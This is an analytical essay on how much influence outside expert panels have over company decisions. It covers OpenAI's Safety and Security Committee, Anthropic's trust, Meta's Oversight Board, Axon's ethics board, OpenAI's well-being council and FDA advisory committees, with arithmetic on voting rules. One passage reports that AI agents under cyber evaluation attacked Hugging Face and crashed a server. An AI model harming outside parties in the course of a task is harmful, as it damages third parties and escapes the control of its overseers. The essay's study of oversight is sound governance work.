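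All these powers belong to directors. The agreement mentions outside experts only as advisers to the state. The attorney general may hire them at the nonprofit's expense to review changes that require 21 days' notice. Model releases are not among those changes. An outside panel could only try to persuade the SSC to use its powers.

### What the SSC is known to have done

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

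He answered the following May, while testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion. Not For Private Gain (2026), in its September review of the company's compliance, quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for information or data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

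The testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC has influenced release decisions. Kolter was under oath and gave a number, but he was describing his own committee, in a case where OpenAI had an interest in showing that its oversight worked. He did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A two-month delay to repair a safeguard would show considerable influence, much more than a two-day wait for a missing test result, especially if the launch held up by that wait was already late.

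If a launch has to wait for the committee's review, members can delay it by asking for evidence they have not seen, without invoking a formal power or accusing anyone of recklessness. An outside panel could delay a launch in the same way if the company had to answer its questions first.

Kolter gave his evidence before the hardest decisions of 2026. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation as its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and steps to slow training, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The SSC may have required the pauses, approved the restart or merely heard about both. There seems to be no public record of its role, so these pauses cannot count as evidence of the committee's influence.

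A committee with power only over launches could not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during testing, before there was any release to halt. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

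The SSC's authority may well be wider than that. The California agreement lets it oversee model development as well as deployment, and the approval right covers the corporation's "actions relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right or said whether resuming an evaluation counts as such an action. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards.

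The committee also needs staff, since its members are part-time directors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, particularly if the SSC could hire staff. Ten months after the restructuring, the review he signed with four others found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. The corporation must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what those are if there is a dispute. The SSC therefore appears able to get analysts, and perhaps to hire an outside panel, but OpenAI has not publicly shown it doing either.

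The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors has a similar weakness. At the time of the review, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the directors would have had to discipline themselves. Paul Christiano joined soon afterwards, becoming the second person with a vote only on the nonprofit's board. He wrote on joining that developers should slow development "as necessary", so at least one member of the SSC has publicly accepted the case for delay.

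On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the agreement, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight" despite knowing the models were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Reports of the complaint mention no allegation against the SSC by name, but the OpenAI Foundation, which includes the SSC, is a defendant alongside the corporation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

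The reported claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on the 2025 agreement. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case goes to trial, it may reveal what the SSC knew before July.

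### Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove some of its directors. When the company announced the trust in September 2023, it had five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The trust holds this power through a special class of shares, and its share of the board seats was to grow in stages to a majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. The company picked the first trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024 for his government job. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

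The trustees cannot stop a model's release themselves. If they learned that Anthropic planned a reckless launch in three weeks, they could warn the directors or replace the ones they had elected, but the new directors would have to learn the facts, meet and overrule the chief executive before the launch. The power to replace directors is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions. It may also affect decisions that the trustees never hear about, since directors know who can replace them.

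Anthropic designed the trust so that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's announcement did not give the required percentages, but said that they would rise as the trust gained power. The override protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but it also means that enough investors acting together could remove the trust's power in a dispute over money.

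Meta's Oversight Board can rule on whether a particular post should stay up, and Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. Anthropic's trustees lack this power, though they can choose directors, which the board cannot. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta may refuse these but must reply publicly within 60 days, an arrangement known as comply or explain.

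By the board's own count in December 2025, Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This suggests that requiring an answer can achieve a good deal, but the figure probably overstates the board's influence. Meta may have already planned some of the changes, and a company can accept many small changes while refusing a few important ones. In its earlier progress reports, the board distinguished between changes it could confirm using published information and changes Meta only said it had made. An AI company's panel would need to make the same distinction, since the public cannot see most internal safeguards.

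A company can let a panel decide individual cases and still keep control by setting the general policies itself. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. It could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but Meta didn't need its consent to change the rules. An AI company could likewise leave its panel a veto over each release while raising the thresholds that define a dangerous model. The California agreement guards against this by letting the SSC halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's thresholds.

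The design of Meta's Oversight Board would also need adapting for a panel on AI model releases. The Board usually rules after a post has appeared or Meta has removed it, and Meta can then take the post down or restore it. A release panel would have to rule beforehand, with less evidence about what the model does in use.

### The argument for a veto

The case for giving an outside panel a veto rests on five premises.

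1. Some releases could cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Managers under commercial pressure will sometimes approve such a release when a disinterested expert would not.
3. A panel with enough access would recognise many of these releases and rarely object to safe ones.
4. Managers would override some of the panel's warnings if it had any weaker power.
5. The harm that a veto prevents outweighs the benefits that it withholds.

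The first premise is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot recall copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but by then someone may have used it to do lasting damage.

The second is plausible but hard to measure. The attorneys general evidently took the risk seriously, since they barred OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. However, a disaster would seriously harm the company, and OpenAI did pause work on Astra.

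The third premise depends on who sits on the panel and what they see. A veto adds nothing if the company has chosen members who would never use it.

Evidence on the fourth power, veto, is thin. Kolter's statement that nobody resisted OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might suggest that a request is enough, but his committee could have halted the release if management had refused. We therefore can't infer how OpenAI would treat the same request from advisers it could ignore.

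The fifth premise involves values as well as probabilities. A blocked model might have helped doctors or network defenders, and those losses are real even though nobody can name the people affected. The argument therefore supports a narrow veto, perhaps over the release of weights and models at the Critical level, more strongly than a veto over every new product.

One objection to giving experts a veto is that they would be unaccountable. Shareholders can replace directors, and in OpenAI's case two attorneys general can question them, whereas a panel of professors might answer to no one. The experts might also be too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice if they blocked a useful model. These concerns are a good argument for requiring written reasons and fixed terms, and for letting an independent body remove members for misconduct. They are a weaker argument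 for leaving the decision entirely to managers, who also do not answer to most of the people a dangerous model could harm.

A veto could also blur legal responsibility. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, so a company might cite a panel's approval in its defense if a model later caused harm. Panel members might fear lawsuits and demand insurance or indemnities. A company can reduce the problem by giving the panel a right to block a release but no role in approving one. If the panel does not object, the company still decides whether to release the model and is responsible for that decision.

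A panel that needs four weeks to review every model would delay releases and put the company behind its competitors, and a less careful rival might gain most. Delay can even increase risk if the new model fixes a fault in the one already in use. It helps to set fixed deadlines, start reviews early and restrict the veto to the few models that might cause severe harm. Even then, a company that is the only one with such a panel would be at a competitive disadvantage, which is a reason for rules that bind several developers.

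The fact that a panel has never used its veto proves little by itself about whether the power is worth having. If 1% of planned releases are dangerous, there is about an 82% chance that none of twenty in a row will be, and even a perfect panel would then have nothing to veto. Some critics might still doubt the power's worth, because members may suspect that the company would abolish the panel after its first veto, and so save it for an emergency that never seems serious enough. The formal delays and informal questions that Kolter described are more useful evidence than a count of vetoes.

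### How many votes should block a release?

A company that accepts the argument still has to decide how many members must object. Suppose a panel has five independent experts. Each spots a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. If any one of them can veto a release, the panel misses a danger only when all five miss it, so it catches

1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997, or 99.97% of dangers.

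But a safe model gets through only if all five avoid a false alarm. The panel therefore wrongly blocks

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41% of safe models.

If a veto takes a majority, at least three of the five must spot the danger. Adding the chances that exactly three, four or five of them do gives

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

The same calculation with a 10% false-alarm rate gives 0.9%. The table also gives the result for two objections. Its last column assumes that all five experts rely on one company briefing, which omits the danger 30% of the time.

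| Objections needed to block | Dangers caught | Safe models blocked | Dangers caught with the shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% | 70.0% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% | 69.5% |
| Three (a majority) | 94.2% | 0.9% | 65.9% |

When panel members have independent evidence, whether one objection or a majority of three should block a release depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are. A single veto catches about 5.8 percentage points more of the dangerous models than majority rule does, but it also blocks about 40 points more of the safe ones. If one planned release in ten is dangerous, the single veto is worthwhile only when releasing a dangerous model does at least 63 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If one in a hundred is dangerous, the harm must be about 690 times as great. Majority rule looks better for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a model that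 could help to kill thousands of people may do enough harm to justify a single veto even at the 690 threshold.

The two-objection rule is a compromise between a single veto and a majority vote, but it treats the experts as interchangeable. On a real panel, perhaps only two of the five could judge a biological danger, and the other three would see no reason to object. A majority vote would then never catch the danger, while the two-objection rule would catch it 64% of the time and a single veto 96%.

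A company could avoid much of this problem by separating delay from veto. Any one member could delay a launch for two weeks, and a majority could then block it. In the original example, 41% of safe releases would wait two weeks, which averages about 0.8 weeks across all safe releases. A virologist who noticed something alarming would have time to explain it to the other members, who could check the evidence before voting.

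No voting rule can catch more than 70% of dangers, because the company's briefing leaves out the other 30%. Five experts given the same briefing know no more about those dangers than one would. A false alarm might still block a dangerous model by luck, but the panel would not know what was wrong with the model, and the company could release it unchanged after answering the mistaken objection. If the panel obtained enough evidence of its own to reduce the omissions from 30% to 10%, a majority would catch about 85% of dangers, up from 66%, which is a far larger gain than any change in the voting rule could bring.

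A panel with the power to delay should be able to use it before any member has found a danger. The company could agree that the review period begins only when the panel has received the records it asked for. Management would then have a reason to hand over the records quickly, and members would not have to object to a model just to get the evidence they need to judge it.

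## When companies and their advisers disagreed

Axon, OpenAI and Twitter each appointed outsiders who could advise but not delay or veto anything. When a company disregarded their advice, the advisers could argue, leave or make the dispute public. Open conflict is more informative than agreement because it shows that the company and the panel wanted different things.

### Axon and face recognition

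Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By then the board had eleven members, including specialists in computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon had promised to involve them at the earliest stages of new products. They could put detailed questions to its engineers, and Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, regularly attended their meetings. In return, they signed limited confidentiality agreements, which let them discuss a product once Axon had made it public but not if Axon never brought it to production.

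After a year of meetings, the board advised that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras, partly because it performed unequally across races and genders. The board asked Axon to reply in public and to commit not to develop face-matching products at all, either for cameras or for its online evidence store. Axon replied on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. The Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) announced that Axon had agreed to keep the technology off its products. (The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings and research.)

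Smith's own promise was narrower. Complex quoted him as saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", which left room for research, other products and a change of mind. Smith also mentioned technical limitations, so Axon may have had little worth selling in 2019. But he told an interviewer that without the board the company might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. Chief executives rarely credit advisers so plainly with changing a decision, although the remark also made Axon look responsible.

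The promise held for about six years. In December 2025 Edmonton's police began a limited trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The technology may have improved enough to answer the objections of 2019, but Friedman and most of his fellow board members had resigned in 2022 in a dispute about drones and were no longer on the board to judge it.

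### Drones armed with Tasers

The board had spent about a year on a proposal to let police try out drones armed with Tasers, Axon's electric stun weapons. In the proposed pilot, officers would use a drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. A majority opposed the idea both times it came up, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. The second vote, in spring 2022, was 8–4. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and started work on a public report.

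On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith responded by proposing that Axon develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and station them in schools and other public places, connected to surveillance cameras (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). Axon told the board two days before announcing the plan on 2 June, according to a Protocol report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. The members pleaded with the company to hold back. Friedman told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any use in schools.

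Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned together on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and its plan depended on the constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

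Eight members of Axon's ethics board voted against the pilot, and nine later resigned. The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* put the board at twelve members. If that is right, and the same twelve people voted, at least one of those who resigned had supported the pilot. That person would have accepted a small trial but objected to the new plan, or to the way Axon announced it. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) put the board at thirteen, in which case one of the nine who resigned may not have voted.

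Axon paused the project as the resignations became public, and said that it had meant its announcement to start a conversation. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, since losing most of an ethics board over a product is embarrassing. But Smith had said that a Taser drone could be years away, so Axon gave up no immediate sales by pausing. It also kept its interest in drones. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company later bought a maker of military drones, by which time the nine members who resigned were no longer on the board. The purchase does not show that Axon had resumed work on the Taser drone.

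### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI had a looser mandate than Axon's board. OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025 with eight members: David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed their fields as psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction, child development and clinical practice. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but said "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Unlike Axon, it did not promise to consult the council at the earliest stage of a new product.

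The same week, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). The announcement surprised even some of OpenAI's staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The council therefore seems unlikely to have advised on the plan beforehand.

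OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and every member objected, according to the *Journal*. They argued that erotic conversations could make users unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, citing users who had died by suicide, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". NDTV, citing the same investigation, reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time in tests. A stricter system would mistake more adults for minors, an error some adult users were already complaining about.

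The company did not drop the plan. In March a spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI was postponing the feature to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. After the *Journal* published its story, the company was still saying that the feature would produce written smut but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. In September there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

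Only part of this account rests on documents or named speakers. OpenAI published the council's mandate, Altman himself announced the feature, and the company confirmed both the postponement and the hold. But the public knows about the January meeting only through the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, and neither OpenAI nor the council seems to have published the advice. It is also unclear whether the members took a formal vote. The Decoder wrote "voted" in its summary but then described the members as having "unanimously pushed back".

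The best evidence that the council had some influence is that OpenAI's stated reason for the hold was close to what the council had reportedly said in January. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before it decided on a product, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). But OpenAI continued with the plan for about two months after hearing the objection, and it had other reasons to stop.

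The *Financial Times*, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that employees and investors were worried about the effects of sexualised AI on society and that OpenAI wanted to focus on its core products. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentioned trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic material. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, pointed to lawsuits over users' suicides and to the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, a rival chatbot. Any of these might have been enough to make OpenAI drop the plan. The council may have had more effect through the newspaper than in the meeting, because the leak gave worried employees and investors an expert opinion to cite.

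Thubron also reported that OpenAI later dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who had opposed the feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and that her opposition had nothing to do with it.

No member of the council seems to have resigned publicly over adult mode. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Johansen and Przybylski. OpenAI did not explain why, and people leave such groups for many reasons, so the change is not evidence of a protest.

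### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter had consulted its Trust and Safety Council since 2016. By 2022 nearly a hundred outside organisations and specialists belonged to it. They advised without pay on subjects such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide, but did not decide policy or rule on individual posts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He soon promised to form a new council on content moderation, and said the company would make no major content decisions and reinstate no accounts before it met. In November, before any such council was in place, he restored Donald Trump's account after polling users. On 8 December, three members of Twitter's existing advisory council, Anne Collier, Eirliani Abdul Rahman and Lesley Podesta, resigned and said publicly that users' safety was declining. The remaining members were due to meet Twitter's representatives by video on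 12 December. Shortly before the meeting, the company emailed them that it was disbanding the council, which it called "not the best structure" for getting outside advice. The members gave the email to the press.

Musk had inherited the group and apparently did not want it. The dispute was not about a particular piece of advice that the company had refused, as the Axon and OpenAI disputes were. Nothing required Musk to keep the group, just as nothing had required Google to keep its council in 2019. Dissolving it brought some bad publicity, but he had already accepted a great deal of that in his first weeks. The members' years of good relations with Twitter's managers did not help them, because those managers had left.

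### When a threat to resign is credible

Advisers who may lose their seats anyway risk less by threatening to leave. Whether the threat works depends on how much their departure would harm the company and whether the company believes they would go.

Suppose that a planned release is worth 10 to a company, in any unit, and that a public resignation by its panel would cost it 25. If the company puts the chance that the members would really leave at *p*, it should give way when

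25 × *p* > 10,

which means when *p* is above 40%. A confidentiality agreement reduces the cost. If the members can announce that they have left but not why, reporters have little to write about, and the cost might fall from 25 to 8. The company would then go ahead even if it were certain that they would resign.

Members who resign give up their influence over later decisions. Suppose a panel will review eight more decisions before its members' terms end, and its advice changes one decision in four. By resigning now, they would give up two changes. If they care only about results, they should resign only if that would do more good than those two changes, and a company that understands this will doubt their threat. If the company starts ignoring them and the rate falls to one in twenty, they would give up only 0.4 of a change on average, and the threat becomes believable. An influential panel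 can therefore find it harder to make a believable threat to resign than one the company ignores. Axon's nine members resigned when they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner", which roughly fits this reasoning.

Some members would leave even if the calculation favoured staying, because they could not in good conscience lend their names to a plan or because their colleagues elsewhere would think less of them. A company has good reason to believe these members when they say they will leave, and less reason to believe someone who depends on the fee.

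The number of members who leave also matters, because a company can replace one and describe the departure as a personal matter, but it can hardly do so with nine out of twelve.

Panel members can usually resign only once. After they leave, the company has already taken the bad publicity and can replace them with people who are less likely to object. Members can threaten to resign more than once if the company gives way, but if it refuses and they stay, it will take their next threat less seriously. A panel that reviews ten models a year therefore has to save resignation for the worst of them, which makes it a poor substitute for a power to delay.

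Confidentiality may weaken advisers at an AI company more than it did at Axon. If the 2019 terms still applied in 2022, Smith freed the board to speak about the drones by announcing them. An AI company can train a model and use it internally for months without announcing it, and some of the plans that most worry a panel may never become public. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks, but it may not protect outside advisers, who are not normally employees.

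American securities law partly solves this problem for company directors. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must generally disclose the resignation within four business days and describe the dispute. It must also file any letter the director has written about it. An AI company could similarly agree in its panel's contract to announce each resignation within a few days and let the departing member state whether a safety decision was the reason, while the technical details stayed secret. In the example above, this might restore many of the consequences that confidentiality had removed.

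Advisers who leak can apply pressure repeatedly without giving up their seats. But readers cannot check an anonymous account or know what it omits, and the company may respond by telling the panel less. People who kept the discussions confidential also come under suspicion. Nobody has said publicly whether the *Journal*'s account of the January meeting came from council members, employees or someone else.

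A right to publish disagreements avoids most of these problems, and members can use it every time they disagree. In 2019 Axon's board used its public report to ask for a public answer, and Axon gave one the same day without anyone resigning. The right still depends on the company being willing to keep consulting people who criticise it. In 2022 Axon announced its plan before the board could finish its report on the earlier pilot.

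### Does quiet advice win more changes?

Many people who advise companies would say that open conflict is a sign of failure and that patient, private advice achieves more. Some evidence supports this view. Even the members who resigned from Axon's board said their advice had led the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to create a group of community leaders to comment on its products. OpenAI wrote that its advisers' comments had shaped the tone of the messages telling parents that a teenager may be in distress. Employees may speak more freely to an adviser who will not repeat what they say, and Axon's board members thought their confidentiality agreements had encouraged frank conversation for this reason. Managers can also drop a bad idea more easily if nobody outside the company knows they had it.

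Advisers who quarrel publicly with a company can also lose their access to it. When Axon took up face recognition again, Friedman could criticise the trial in the press but could no longer privately question the engineers.

The quiet successes that people report tend to be small concessions, though, such as rewording a message to parents rather than giving up a product. Advisers and companies both like to think that the advice mattered, so their accounts may exaggerate its effect. Confidentiality makes advice look less effective by hiding some successes. Under Axon's terms, for example, board members could not normally disclose that they had talked the company out of a product before it became public. Because of both problems, counting the public cases cannot settle the argument.

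Private advice may also work because managers listen more carefully to someone who could publish a criticism or resign. If so, a panel that gave up those options to seem cooperative would find that its advice had less influence.

To test the claim, companies would have to record their plans before the panel comments, and someone independent would have to estimate the cost of each recommendation before anyone knows the company's answer. After setting aside any recommendations that would be dangerous to publish, companies could choose at random which of the rest to publish at once and which to keep private for a year. If the contrary view is right, companies should adopt more of the private recommendations than the published ones, even when comparing only expensive recommendations.

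To distinguish reliably between adoption rates of 60% and 75%, such an experiment would need about 150 recommendations in each group, or 300 in total. A panel that made 20 a year would take 15 years to produce that many, so several companies would have to pool their results. Managers would also know that the private recommendations would be published after a year, which might make them more willing to follow those too. To learn whether advice works when nobody will ever publish it, researchers would need another group of panels with no right to publish.

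## How far expert panels change decisions in medicine and industrial safety

AI companies have far fewer than the 300 recommendations such an experiment would need, but US drug regulation has a record on that scale. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, has asked outside specialists to vote in public on individual drugs. Anyone can compare the votes with what the agency then did.

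### How an FDA advisory committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a subject such as cancer drugs or medical devices. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the agency chooses and screens their members. The FDA generally appoints members through a published request for nominations, for terms of up to four years, although the health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly. Each of the two committees that review opioid painkillers has 11 regular voting members, one of whom represents consumers. The agency can add temporary members for a single meeting, which lets it bring in a specialist on a rare disease but also gives it another chance to choose who votes.

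Before each meeting, FDA panel members disclose any financial interests linked to the meeting's subject, including those of a spouse or dependent child. A member with a conflict normally has to stay away, but the FDA can grant a waiver if it needs the member's expertise badly enough or considers the interest too small to matter. It must publish the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025 it admitted a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, because the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

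Across 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. It also cleared members seven times despite ties that might have made them look partial, and it does not publish those clearances. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its ten-step guidance on judging financial conflicts and had not replaced it by March 2026. So although outsiders can read each waiver, they cannot check whether the agency treats similar interests alike.

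Before an FDA advisory committee meets, agency staff and the drug's maker each write a briefing document, and the agency normally publishes both at least two business days ahead. At the meeting, the company presents its trials, FDA reviewers present their own analysis of the same data, and members of the public can speak. Committee members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can wait to see how the chair votes, and then explain their votes in turn. A panel at an AI company often hears only the company's analysis, whereas an FDA committee also hears one from reviewers who gain nothing from a sale.

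### How often the agency follows the votes

The FDA's action matched its advisory committees' votes in 262 of 298 cases (88%), according to Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They examined all 409 meetings that the agency's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with what the agency had done by 30 November 2022. They left out meetings without a relevant vote, tied votes, votes that a later vote replaced and a few cases they could not classify.

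For new drugs, the figures were as follows.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval (147) | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval (60) | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The overall match between votes and decisions on new drugs was also 88%. They would have matched about 62% of the time even if they had been unrelated, because the committees supported most drugs and the agency approved most drugs. The gap between 97% and 33% is better evidence that they were connected.

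After a negative committee vote, the FDA often approved the drug later instead of refusing it permanently. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The agency also followed 23 of 26 votes on the safety of drugs already on sale. In the other three, it declined to take a step the committee wanted.

In a 2019 *Milbank Quarterly* study of meetings from 2008 to 2015, Zhang and colleagues found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went against its advisers 22% of the time and was more often the stricter party when the two disagreed. Daval and colleagues found that, by 2022, the agency had instead been more lenient than its advisers in 20 of their 25 disagreements over new drugs.

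Most of this contrast seems to come from how long the researchers tracked FDA decisions after each vote. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year. In the later study, one year after the votes, the FDA had not yet approved 22 drugs that the committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed, so it was stricter than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements. It later approved most of the 22, as well as additional drugs that the committees had opposed.

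Some of the late approvals followed new trials, so the agency was not necessarily overruling the committee. But it seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence, and held a second vote on only eight drugs. Six of them had lost the first vote and won the second, and the agency approved all eight.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

A panel can agree with every decision without changing any, like Panel A in the earlier example. Daval and colleagues accept that the committees may only have predicted what the FDA was already going to do. They also suggest that the agency may organise meetings to favour the decision it already wants.

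The FDA, for example, writes the questions its advisory committees vote on. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should wait for the results of a trial. A member who thought a drug promising could vote to wait, but might have voted yes if asked only whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The committees voted to wait, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

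The FDA also picks the temporary members, who cast about half the votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compared temporary and permanent members across 88 meetings. The majority view of the temporary members matched the FDA's later action 87.5% of the time, against 80.7% for the permanent members. The gap is small enough to be chance, though it is in the direction one would expect if the agency were choosing temporary members who agreed with it.

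A better test of influence would start with the FDA staff's briefing documents, which show what the reviewers thought before the advisory committee voted. If the staff criticised a drug, the committee supported it and the agency then approved it, the committee's vote would be a plausible cause of the approval. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the vote from the effects of new data or pressure from patients.

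The best-known case of the FDA going against a committee's advice is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The committee voted almost unanimously against it in November 2020, and the FDA approved it in June 2021. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, the senior author of the 2023 study. He is therefore not neutral on whether the FDA listens to its advisers, but the study's counts come from public records that others can check.

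*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 research review, interprets those counts as a sign that the FDA uses committees for legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That may be true, but the counts do not show the FDA's motive. The agency could also skip a meeting because meetings are expensive to prepare or because new trial results have already settled the matter.

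### Financial ties and votes

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

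If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, these odds would mean that about 60% of members tied only to its maker and 83% of those on the maker's advisory board also voted for it. Some of this difference may arise because companies recruit experts who already think well of their products.

On the FDA's committees, advisers who worked for a company and none of its competitors favoured that company most. AI companies may want the same exclusivity to protect their secrets, but it may make their panels less independent.

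The FDA now admits few members with direct financial conflicts. According to GAO, waivers for such conflicts never exceeded about 4% of participants in any year from 2015 to 2024. Indirect ties are harder to catch. The agency has paid less attention to members who are active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies, as Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. An AI panel could have the same problem with a member whose university laboratory or charity depends on a developer's donations.

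### When the agency stops asking

Advisers can influence only the decisions they are consulted on. The FDA's human drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half to 6%, according to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite. The agency still followed most of the committees' votes, so the rate of agreement alone would not have revealed the decline.

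The number of FDA advisory committee meetings fell again in 2025, to seven, and the agency went against the committee after three of them, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). From 2020 to 2024 it had gone against its committees 16% of the time. Seven meetings are too few to prove that the FDA's attitude changed, because even at the earlier rate it would have about a 9% chance of disagreeing at least three times in seven.

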